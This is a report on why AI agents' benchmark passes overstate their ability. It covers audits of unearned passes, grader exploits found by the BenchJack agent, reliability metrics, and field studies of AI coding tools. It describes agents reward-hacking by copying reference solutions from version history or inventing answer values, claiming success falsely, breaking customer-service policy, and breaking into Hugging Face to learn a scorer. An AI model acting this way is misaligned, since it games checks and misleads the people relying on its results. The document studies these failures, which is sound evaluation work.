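The same author was harsher in every disagreement. Together with the published figures, this implies that both authors called 33 runs unearned and one legitimate, and split on the other five. They therefore agreed on only one of the six passes that at least one of them considered legitimate. κ was higher for the three-way label, at 0.54. The judges matched the authors on all 31 runs where the authors agreed on that label, but those runs exclude the hard cases and include almost no legitimate passes, so the check gives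 little idea of how often the judges label a legitimate pass unearned.

### Fewer passes, more of them earned

The highest violation rates were on SWE-bench Pro. On 49 tasks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the later Claude Fable 5 both passed, the rate was 24% for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 had a rate of 11% on the 36 tasks it passed. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 Codex to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. In many of the violations, the model found the reference solution in the project's version history.

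The table gives the full counts for SWE-bench Pro. The last column is the number of passes that Luo and colleagues report, minus both kinds of unearned pass.

| Model | Tasks | Passed | Violations | Other unearned | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (three attempts) | 70 | 66 | 22 | 0 | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 | 29 | 73 |
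| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 2 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 92 |

GPT-6 Astra earned 92 of its passes and GPT-5.6 Sol earned only 31, even though Astra had a slightly lower pass rate, with eight fewer passes on the same tasks. Fable 5.1 likewise earned 19 more passes than Fable 5 despite passing 16 fewer tasks. Opus 4.7 is harder to compare because it had three attempts at each task, which gave it more chances both to pass and to commit a violation.

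Even without access to the answers, Sol might have fixed some of the 73 bugs for which its passes were unearned, so the number it could solve is between 31 and 104. Astra could solve between 92 and 96, assuming it couldn't solve the tasks it failed. The ranges overlap, so the audit doesn't prove that Astra is the better programmer, but it does show that Sol's perfect score is very weak evidence of its ability.

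The perfect scores are also suspicious. Luo and colleagues describe the tasks as a stratified sample of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, but the best pass rate that OpenAI cited for all 731 was 80.3%. Two models would be unlikely to pass all 104 tasks in an ordinary sample, so the set probably contains only tasks that both had already passed. Any other model would then tend to score lower through the regressional mechanism, which could explain why Astra passed eight fewer. It would not explain why Astra earned three times as many passes as Sol.

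The models also may not have worked under the same conditions. Luo and colleagues kept the settings of the original runs, which differed in whether an agent could access the internet or the version history. Across all five benchmarks, violations involving reference solutions or other hidden answers, mostly reached through version history, fell from 84 for Sol to 1 for Astra, and from 33 for Fable 5 to 7 for Fable 5.1. Blocked access to version history could explain some of the drop, and Luo and colleagues decline to attribute it to better alignment in the newer models. Astra earned its 92 passes in either case, but they may not mean that it is less inclined to cheat.

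The differences are smaller on the other benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Sol passed 82 tasks and Astra 72, but Sol earned only 71 of its passes, while Astra earned all 72. On MCP Atlas, no model's violation rate exceeded 3.8%.

The number of earned passes fell from 73 for GPT-5.1 Codex to 31 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the score stayed at 104. This resembles a reversal, except that the score could not rise because it was already at its maximum. GPT-5.6 Sol demonstrated less ability than GPT-5.1 Codex, but it may not be less able.

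### Four checks on a recorded pass

An agent can work honestly and still get an unreliable score, for instance by happening to succeed on the one run that counted. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (October 2026), Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues at Centific, which sells data and evaluation services for AI, put recorded passes through four checks. The main study covers 84 passes by five models on 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. A further study covers 180 passes by five models, taken from Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard.

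| Check | What makes a pass fail | Agents' Last Exam (84 passes) | Terminal-Bench (180 passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-grading | The grader, run again on the saved files, does not confirm the pass, or cannot be run | 34 | 24 |
| Value tracing | The agent did not compute a value it had to compute, or left no values to trace | 31 | 19 |
| False claims | The agent reported success despite a specific defect | 7 | 12 |
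| Stability | Five runs of the task do not all fall in the same score band | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four | | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

A pass can fail several checks, so it can be counted in more than one row. On Agents' Last Exam, re-grading removes the most passes, and value tracing removes nearly as many. On Terminal-Bench, the stability check removes far more passes than any other check.

The checks differ greatly in strictness. Re-grading fails a pass even when the evidence is only missing. Ten of the 34 failures were on tasks whose grader can't run offline. Excluding those tasks, 19 of 74 passes (25.7%) clear every check. In another 23 cases, the benchmark's own grader rejected the saved work it had supposedly accepted. The original pass may have been wrong, or the re-run may have lacked something that was available the first time.

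Value tracing searches the commands the agent ran and the files it read for the source of each answer value. In one medical task, GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks by copying from the instructions a value it was supposed to compute. Unclear cases go to a model judge, which votes three times, and a case counts as clean unless a majority of the votes go against it. Of the 31 audit failures, 22 were for copying or making up a value, and the other nine left no basis for a verdict. Sediqin and colleagues checked by hand all 63 findings of copied or made-up values for two of the models, including those on failed runs, and upheld every one.

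To test the check, the researchers planted the right answer in honest runs. It caught 36 of 38 cases in which the value had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 in which the value came from code the agent had run, because a made-up number then looks like a computed one.

The false-claims check is lenient because it fails an agent only when there is a concrete defect behind the claim, not for overstatement alone. It also relies on the re-grading result, so the two checks are not independent. The stability check is strict and fails even a fully earned pass if one of five runs falls in a different band. The 22.6% therefore does not measure the share of passes that were earned. The clearest evidence of unearned passes is the 22 copied or invented answers, about a quarter of the 84.

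Some of the models are successive versions, so their results are evidence on whether the goal rises with the proxy. On Terminal-Bench, recorded passes rose from 34 for Claude Opus 5 to 47 for Opus 5.5, and the number that cleared all four checks rose from 16 to 27. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, recorded passes rose from 19 to 37, and the number that cleared rose from 2 to 14. In both cases the proxy rose by a large margin and the goal rose with it. On Agents' Last Exam, however, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each had 20 recorded passes, and 8 cleared for Opus 5 but only 4 for Opus 5.5. With so few passes the difference could be chance, and the Opus 5.5 runs came from a later campaign.

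### Right outcomes through broken rules

An agent can also complete a task but break the rules along the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this corrupt success. They used τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and an online shop and scores an agent mainly on whether the right changes end up in the database. An agent that cancels the correct booking gets full credit, even if it told the customer about a refund rule that doesn't exist.

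Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 check each successful run on six points, such as whether the agent followed company policy, reported data accurately and did what it claimed to have done. Depending on the model and setting, 27% to 78% of successful runs failed at least one check.

| Model (shop tasks) | Original success rate | Success with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |
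| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |

Mistral's model scores higher than Kimi's on the original benchmark but lower once violations count, so a shop that chose by the original score would get the model that more often misinforms customers or breaks policy. However, the stricter score disqualifies a run for any violation, whether the agent misstated a minor rule or gave a refund to someone who wasn't entitled to one.

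GPT-5 was also one of the three models under test, and came out best. Cao and colleagues partly address this by reading all 131 flagged airline successes themselves, and they confirmed about 94% to 95% of the flags for each model. This shows that the judge seldom flagged a run wrongly, but not how many violations it missed in the runs of GPT-5 or the other models.

### The judge is a proxy too

These audits replace one proxy, the grader's result, with another, a language model's assessment of the record. The assessment draws on more evidence, but it can be wrong in predictable ways, and an agent could learn to exploit those errors.

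Model judges tend to give credit for a well-written account of success, even when the run failed. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), Quinn, Dylan and colleagues found that a small model with general instructions passed 17.3% of failed τ-bench runs. Instructions refined on runs with known outcomes cut this to 11.5%, a difference of only three runs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that announce success after failing, and reports that model judges are systematically bad at catching them. According to Sediqin and colleagues, no judge in that work scored above 0.65 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

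Judges also depend heavily on what the agent writes about its own reasoning. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) cites results from a collection of runs whose makers had asked agents to cheat. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, judges caught 62% of the cheating when they could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when they saw only its commands and the results. A small detector trained for the paper caught 83% with the reasoning and 9% without it.

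This matters for Scale AI's intent condition because an agent that explains what it is doing as it copies a fix is more likely to supply evidence of a violation than one that copies it silently. Models' violation rates could therefore differ partly because some models write down more than others. The problem would grow if a developer rewarded agents only for passes that a judge called legitimate, because training would then favour records that look honest, whether or not the work was honest.

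### What a benchmark permits

Auditors can also examine the benchmark itself, before any agent has exploited it. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe BenchJack, an AI agent they built to read a benchmark's code, look for ways to score points without doing the tasks, and try them through the official scoring procedure. They ran it on ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. It obtained near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks, and reported 219 distinct flaws.

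The worst flaws were in a benchmark's overall design and affected almost every task in it. In some benchmarks, the agent and the grader shared an environment, so the agent could change what the grader relied on. In others, the grader accepted results that the agent could have altered, or the agent could access the answers.

A near-perfect score with no work done is the widest possible level gap, but it shows only what a benchmark allows. Scale AI's audit also covered SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, though possibly in different versions, and found many passes in which the agent had done the work. BenchJack also had the advantage of studying the grader's code in advance. Luo and colleagues cite a separate project in which the attacking agent saw only the task description and could cheat on 16% of 1,968 tasks across five benchmarks.

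Whether an agent cheats may also depend on how much of the scoring it can see. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work by METR in which OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, possibly in part because the scoring function was visible in the first set. During a security evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August 2026 that they seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the scorer worked.

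### Closing one route and leaving another

Blocking the shortcut an agent used to pass a benchmark can leave other shortcuts open. Wang, Li and colleagues had a coding agent repair their ten benchmarks, and almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when they ran BenchJack again on the repaired versions, it found new exploits, and only four of the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half.

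Those four benchmarks already kept the agent well separated from the grader. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the exploitable share below 10% on all of them, and to zero on two. Patching helps much less when the agent and the grader run in the same process, because each patch leaves the agent inside the grading system, so such a benchmark needs a new design.

Luo and colleagues explain the difficulty by distinguishing a route from the information it leads to. Repeating an agent's recorded steps on the repaired task tests whether the route the agent took is closed. This test can't reveal a different route to the same answer, because the recording contains only what the agent did when the old route was open.

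On one SWE-bench Pro task, a repair blocked access to the protected material through the version history, and repeating the recorded steps failed, as it should. But a readable copy of the withheld test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven fresh attempts found it. After the copy was removed, further attempts by two models produced one legitimate pass, and none reached the protected material.

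A few clean runs give only modest reassurance that a task has no leak. If each attempt has a one-in-seven chance of finding a leak, seven attempts will all miss it about a third of the time ((6/7)^7 ≈ 0.34). Getting that risk below 5% takes about 20 attempts. Luo and colleagues accordingly claim only that the agents they tested did not reach the information. A more capable model might search harder, and their repair work covers just three tasks.

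Fresh runs are also needed to find out whether any model can still do the task honestly. In a task from Agents' Last Exam, agents had to reconstruct a robot's structure from its parts, but three models had passed by downloading a finished description, each from a different place. Blocking those addresses individually would have been futile, so the repair cut off internet access entirely. Each model then had three new attempts. Fable 5 passed once, with work that the judges found legitimate, and every other attempt failed.

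## Repeated runs, altered tasks and new test items

An agent that legitimately fixes a bug in one run may fail on the same bug in the next, because language models choose their words partly at random. The four-check audit included a stability check for this reason. The problem also occurs outside benchmarks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that New York City launched for businesses, which gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question.

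A pass rate usually comes from a single attempt at each task, and it covers only the benchmark's tasks as written. Researchers can test how far it generalizes by rerunning the tasks, altering them in ways that shouldn't matter, or writing new ones.

### Two agents that both pass 60%

Suppose agent A always fixes the same 60 of 100 bugs and never fixes the other 40. Agent B has a 60% chance of fixing each of the 100 on each attempt, and its attempts are independent. Both have an expected pass rate of 60%. But a company can give A the bugs it can fix and leave the rest to its developers, whereas with B somebody has to check every fix.

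Two measures based on repeated attempts distinguish these agents. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 60% | 60% |
| Pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| Pass^5 | 60% | 7.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

B has a 0.4⁵, or about 1%, chance of failing five times in a row and a 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, chance of succeeding five times in a row. So B looks far better than A on pass@5 and far worse on pass^5. Pass@k is a reasonable measure for a user who can recognise a good attempt, such as a developer who can use very thorough tests to discard four failures. For anyone who runs the agent once and relies on the result, pass@k overstates the agent's reliability, usually by more as k grows.

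Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's chance of success on a task. A task scores 0 if the agent passes it half the time and 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, so an agent that fails every task gets the maximum score.

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers make n attempts at a task and count the successes, c. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, the estimates are:

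pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

Ten attempts give 120 possible groups of three. If six of the attempts succeed, four groups contain only failures and 20 contain only successes, so pass@3 is 97% and pass^3 is 17%.

Both formulas require separate attempts. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the mistake of setting n to the number of unit tests run on a single attempt. An agent that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1, though neither has solved its task. They call this current practice but demonstrate it on synthetic agents in their own benchmark. Their replacement, reliability@k, counts separate attempts correctly, but it is a strange measure of reliability because it still needs only one success in k. Agent B would score 99% on it at k = 5.

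### How far one run can be off

If agent B attempted 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, its score would have a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points from one full run to the next. Agent A's score would never change, and real agents fall somewhere in between. Bjarnason and colleagues (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench and found that the score from a single run could vary by up to 6 points. That is more than any of the three repair tools lost when Wang, Pradel and Liu ran the full test suites on their patches. A leaderboard lead of two or three points, with one run per agent, is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better. A developer who publishes the best of several runs also gains from the regressional mechanism, without improving the agent.

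A model's time horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. METR's time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, is at least 16 hours at 50% success but only about 3 hours at 80%. Neither figure measures repeatability, because each comes from success rates across many tasks of different lengths. Two agents with the same horizon could differ in how consistently they succeed when they repeat the same task.

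### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues made the most detailed attempt so far to measure reliability separately from accuracy, their term for the pass rate. They took four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve measures.

| Dimension | Measures | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used | Run each task five times and compare the runs |
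| Robustness | Technical faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Divide accuracy under the disturbance by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Compare the agent's stated confidence with its results |
| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of harm | Have a language model look for violations and rate them |

An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help identify which tasks failed. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0.

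The final version of the study, for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. An earlier study had found errors in the other 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Wrong answer keys distort reliability scores as well as pass rates, since an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the grader marks that answer wrong.

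The researchers set temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero wherever they could. Results still varied, probably because of small differences in how the servers did the calculations. Developers often use a higher temperature, so results may vary more in ordinary use than in these runs.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The dimensions also moved at different speeds:

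- Calibration and safety improved noticeably. Recent models break fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation.
- Outcome consistency improved little, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.
- Most models coped well with faults and changed formats. Their sensitivity to reworded instructions varied widely.
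- Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not, and some of the newest models were worse at it than earlier ones.

The only source for the slopes is second-hand. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, an article by the vendor causaLens about the February 2026 preprint, reports that accuracy on GAIA rose by roughly 0.21 a year and reliability by roughly 0.03, a sevenfold difference. The preprint covered 14 models and used a faulty formula for outcome consistency, so the slopes in the final version may differ.

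According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the old formula was faulty because it gave a task zero unless all five runs ended the same way. Four successes out of five scored no better than three. The researchers' original consistency scores of 30% to 75% were in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The corrected formula, (2p − 1)², gives partial credit, with p as the observed success rate. With only five runs, it somewhat overstates consistency. Agent B would score 0.23 on average instead of 0.04, because five runs can agree by chance.

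### Does reliability really lag behind?

The combined reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately so that averaging doesn't hide rare but severe failures. The choice of components greatly affects the score, as can be seen in the tracker's figures for its least and most accurate agents.

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
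|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Combined reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Nearly four-fifths of the difference in combined reliability comes from predictability. Without it, the average of the other two components would rise only from 0.82 to 0.87. But predictability partly depends on accuracy. For every agent on the tracker, the predictability score equals the Brier score, and an agent that always claims to be certain has a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Such an agent would become more "reliable" just by solving more tasks, without getting any better at recognising its failures. Part of the measured gain in reliability may therefore reflect the gain in accuracy.

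Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy. An agent that passes 80% of tasks can't score below 0.36 on it, and one that passes 95% can't score below 0.81. The least accurate agent scores 0.80, fifth among the 15, presumably because it fails most tasks every time.

Other features of the score make progress look slower than it was. Robustness was already at 0.92 for the weakest agent, so a third of the score had almost no room to rise. The combined score could rise by at most 0.31 from its lowest value, while accuracy could rise by 83 points. A fairer comparison is the share of each shortfall that disappeared. Between the two agents in the table, the failure rate falls by about 76% and the shortfall in reliability by about half. Reliability still lags by this measure, but by far less than a factor of seven.

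In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan raise some of these doubts themselves. They concede that the measures are partly subjective, though they chose them before running the experiments. They also note that the linear trend would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. They don't believe this will happen, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. That assumption seems sensible, but they have no data on it and say that only time will tell.

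The study therefore supports a gap in level between accuracy and reliability, which probably widened, but it doesn't show that reliability fell as accuracy rose. The results on GAIA come closest to flattening. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable there than their predecessors, although all the new models were noticeably more accurate. If the goal is an agent whose confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones, the newest models with worse discrimination on GAIA may be a case of reversal. But an agent with 80% accuracy fails only about 33 of GAIA's 165 tasks, which leaves few failures to test this on. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but most models' confidence scores there still carried no information about whether they were right.

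GAIA also had leaks. While preparing the final version, the researchers found that agents could access a file containing the answers, identify the benchmark from file names, and look up the answers on public websites. They fixed all three problems. Leaks like these can raise consistency as well as accuracy, since an agent that looks up the answer every time will pass every time.

### Changing a task without changing its meaning

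An agent that understands a task should do about equally well if someone rewords it. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction. On the tracker, the 15 agents' scores for this test range from 0.76 to 0.96, which would mean they succeeded 4% to 24% less often on the reworded tasks. Some of that drop is probably noise, because the score can't exceed 1 and so a lucky set of runs doesn't cancel out an unlucky one.

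Even an agent's name may affect its score. In a test by Jiang and colleagues, the same Claude model scored 0.988 on reliability@5 when its instructions gave it one name and 0.793 when they gave it another. The test had only ten tasks, though, so the difference is equivalent to failing two of them completely.

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, altered the code instead of the instructions. They wrote 14 kinds of edit that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as renaming a variable, swapping the two branches of a condition, or adding code that never runs. To check this, they applied each edit throughout three projects and ran about 43,000 tests, all of which gave the same results as before.

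The researchers used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. They ran four models, each in two scaffolds, which are programs that let a model open files and run commands. For every task, each combination of model and scaffold made 20 attempts on the original code and one attempt on each of 20 altered versions. The researchers needed the repeated attempts on the original to distinguish the effect of the edits from ordinary variation between runs.

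The pass rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The drop was statistically significant in six, compared with about one expected by chance. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in the simpler scaffold on SWE-bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. Averaged over the four models, the drops ranged from 1.3 to 3.7 points, against original pass rates of 76% to 89%. The agents therefore kept most of the ability they showed on the original code when the code was edited.

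The models' ranking by how well they withstood the edits changed with the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in the simpler scaffold and 5.5 in the other, where it was the most affected of the four models. A buyer who had tested only the simpler scaffold would have thought Qwen one of the safest choices.

The edits also often made successful repairs more expensive, which a pass rate does not measure. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost of runs that solved the task rose in all eight combinations, by 4% to 23%.

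Mahmud and colleagues suggest that such falls would be a sign that models rely on superficial patterns in code. Another possible explanation is that some of the edits make the code harder to read. Two of the edits add dead code containing a name or phrase from the bug report, so that a search for it leads to the wrong place. This would slow down a human developer too. The agents' behaviour may have made the effect smaller. One agent noticed in the version history that somebody had recently altered the code, and undid the changes.

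The experiment also isn't a good test of memorisation. It altered the code but not the bug report, so a model that had seen the official fix during training could still recognise the report and recall the fix.

### Replacing the tasks

The more direct test for memorisation is to use tasks that the model can't have seen. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live regularly collect recent issues from GitHub, so their newest tasks can postdate a model's training. Models trained later may have seen the same issues, so each collection is only reliably new for a limited time. The tasks also change between collections, so a lower score in June than in March may only mean that June's bugs were harder. A fair comparison of two models requires running both on the same collection, with tasks newer than either model's training data.

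When scores fall on new tasks, the pattern of the drops across models is more informative than their size. Suppose three models score 50, 60 and 70 on an old benchmark. The table shows invented results for them on a new one.

| New scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 40, 51, 62 | The new items are harder, and the old benchmark still ranks the models correctly |
| 50, 60, 52 | The third model had memorised some of the old items |
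| 45, 45, 45 | The differences on the old benchmark did not carry over |
| 50, 45, 40 | The models that did better on the old items are worse at new ones |

The first row shows a level gap. In the second, one model's score was inflated, and a buyer who trusted the old benchmark would have chosen that model over a better one. If the three models are successive versions of one product, the third row shows flattening and the fourth shows reversal.

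GSM1k tested whether language models had memorised GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems and answers that developers had long used to test them. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write about a thousand new problems of similar style and difficulty. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8%, and the models more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to fall further, which suggests they had partly memorised it. The leading models showed little sign of this. All the models could solve a fair share of the new problems, so even the inflated scores reflected some real ability. Changing the names and numbers in old problems is a similar test that takes less work. Mahmud and colleagues cite two studies that did this, GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus, in which scores dropped by up to 10%.

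ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a strong counterexample to the idea that popular benchmarks inevitably become poor proxies. For most of a decade, researchers competed to build programs that could name what was in the photographs. They compared their programs on the same test photographs over and over, which is the kind of optimisation pressure that ought to spoil a proxy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar (2019) collected new photographs by following the original procedure as closely as they could, then tested a wide range of existing programs on them.

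Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new photographs, but the ranking of programs hardly changed, and improvements on the old photographs came with slightly larger improvements on the new ones. If the competition had only taught programs the peculiarities of one test set, the later programs should have lost most of their lead. Recht and colleagues concluded that repeated use of the old photographs had not caused the drop, and that the new ones were probably a little harder. The old scores overestimated accuracy on new photographs but were a good guide to which program was better.

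The ImageNet result may not apply to language models. The image programs learned from a separate set of training photographs, whereas a language model may have been trained on the benchmark itself, including the answers. If every model has memorised the old items to about the same extent, all the scores will fall together on the new items and the ranking will hold, just as it would if the new items were harder. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers can give both sets of items to people, or to a model trained before either set was published. If they also do worse on the new set, the new items are harder.

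New items also don't fix faulty grading. If a new set of GitHub issues came with the same kind of tests, those tests would still pass the sort of patches that METR's maintainers rejected, and the models' ranking could stay the same for that reason alone.

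## Field studies of throughput and software quality

Organisations are more likely to track throughput than benchmark scores. The example of the 40-hour week, in which rushing lowered the value of a team's work, was invented. Researchers now have real cases to study because AI tools have sharply raised many developers' output. They mostly have to measure quality through further proxies, such as automatic code warnings or the number of changes a team later undoes.

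### Two randomised trials

Randomised trials give the strongest evidence about cause, and METR (2026) has run two. In one, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, according to a blog summary of the trial by Dubach (2026).

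Developers' estimates of their own speed went up with AI while their actual speed went down, so a manager who used those estimates as a proxy would have gotten the direction of the effect wrong. The goal in this case is speed rather than software quality, so the trial is not evidence that AI made the software worse.

The trial is also a reason to be cautious about surveys. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google's DORA report, a regular survey about software delivery, put AI adoption at 90% in 2025. People can reliably say whether they use a tool, but DORA also relies on self-reports to measure delivery speed and stability, and the developers in METR's trial misjudged even the direction of AI's effect on their own speed.

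The tools of early 2025 are now out of date, and in August 2025 METR began a follow-up study with newer ones. It covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect.

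METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks hides the largest time savings from AI, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably greater than its estimates. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from taking part.

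Some participants told METR that the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, differed depending on whether they could use AI. Comparing how long tasks took does not account for that. A controlled experiment by Borg, Hewett and colleagues, which He, Agarwal and colleagues cite, comes closer to measuring the goal. Developers extended code that others had written with AI, and the experimenters found no maintainability penalty.

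### Cursor in open-source projects

To measure effects that build up over months, researchers have had to study projects that chose to adopt AI coding tools themselves. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The study used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among similar projects that did not adopt Cursor, 1,380 in this case, from the change among adopters over the same months. The result is the effect of adoption, provided that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

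They measured quality with SonarQube, a program that analyzes code without running it. It flags possible faults and security problems and scores how hard the code is to follow.

| Outcome | Average change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits (individual saved changes) | +2.6%, not significant |
| Lines of code added | +28.6% |
| Warnings | +30.3% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0%, not significant |
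| Complexity | +41.6% |

In the first month of using Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, and commits rose by 55%. After two months, neither figure was significantly higher than it would have been without Cursor, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

If the SonarQube scores reflect how easy the code is to work on, this is a reversal. But the scores are project totals, and He, Miller and colleagues attribute much of the increase to growth, since more code usually brings more warnings and more complexity. In a second model, which holds project size and pace of work constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9%. So Cursor seems mainly to have let projects accumulate ordinary problems faster, while making the code somewhat harder to follow. The complexity score was designed for human-written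 code, though, and may penalise AI-written code that is long-winded but easy to check.

The growing complexity probably slowed the projects down, but it can't explain why the whole gain disappeared. He, Miller and colleagues estimate that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel Cursor's effect on output. They think many developers stopped using the tool after the first excitement. Output stayed higher in months when developers were still adjusting their Cursor settings, which is consistent with this explanation.

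The data record only that somebody added a Cursor settings file to the project, not how much anyone used the tool. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so the results may not apply to companies where every change needs a review.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer, which made throughput a target. A study by He, Agarwal and colleagues uses the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

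The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and used colleagues' output in the same months to account for company-wide changes. In their main estimate, AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The estimated average gain over all months since adoption ranges from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

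The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But bug fixes per developer rose more than new features did, 2.6-fold compared with 2.1-fold. He, Agarwal and colleagues could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. A developer who introduces a fault and repairs it later adds two pull requests to the count, one more than a colleague who avoids the fault.

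The largest change was in code review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Review with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the old volume to 32% of the new. The number that received a written comment from a person rose by about two-thirds, so reviewers were doing more work in total, but it was spread over far more code.

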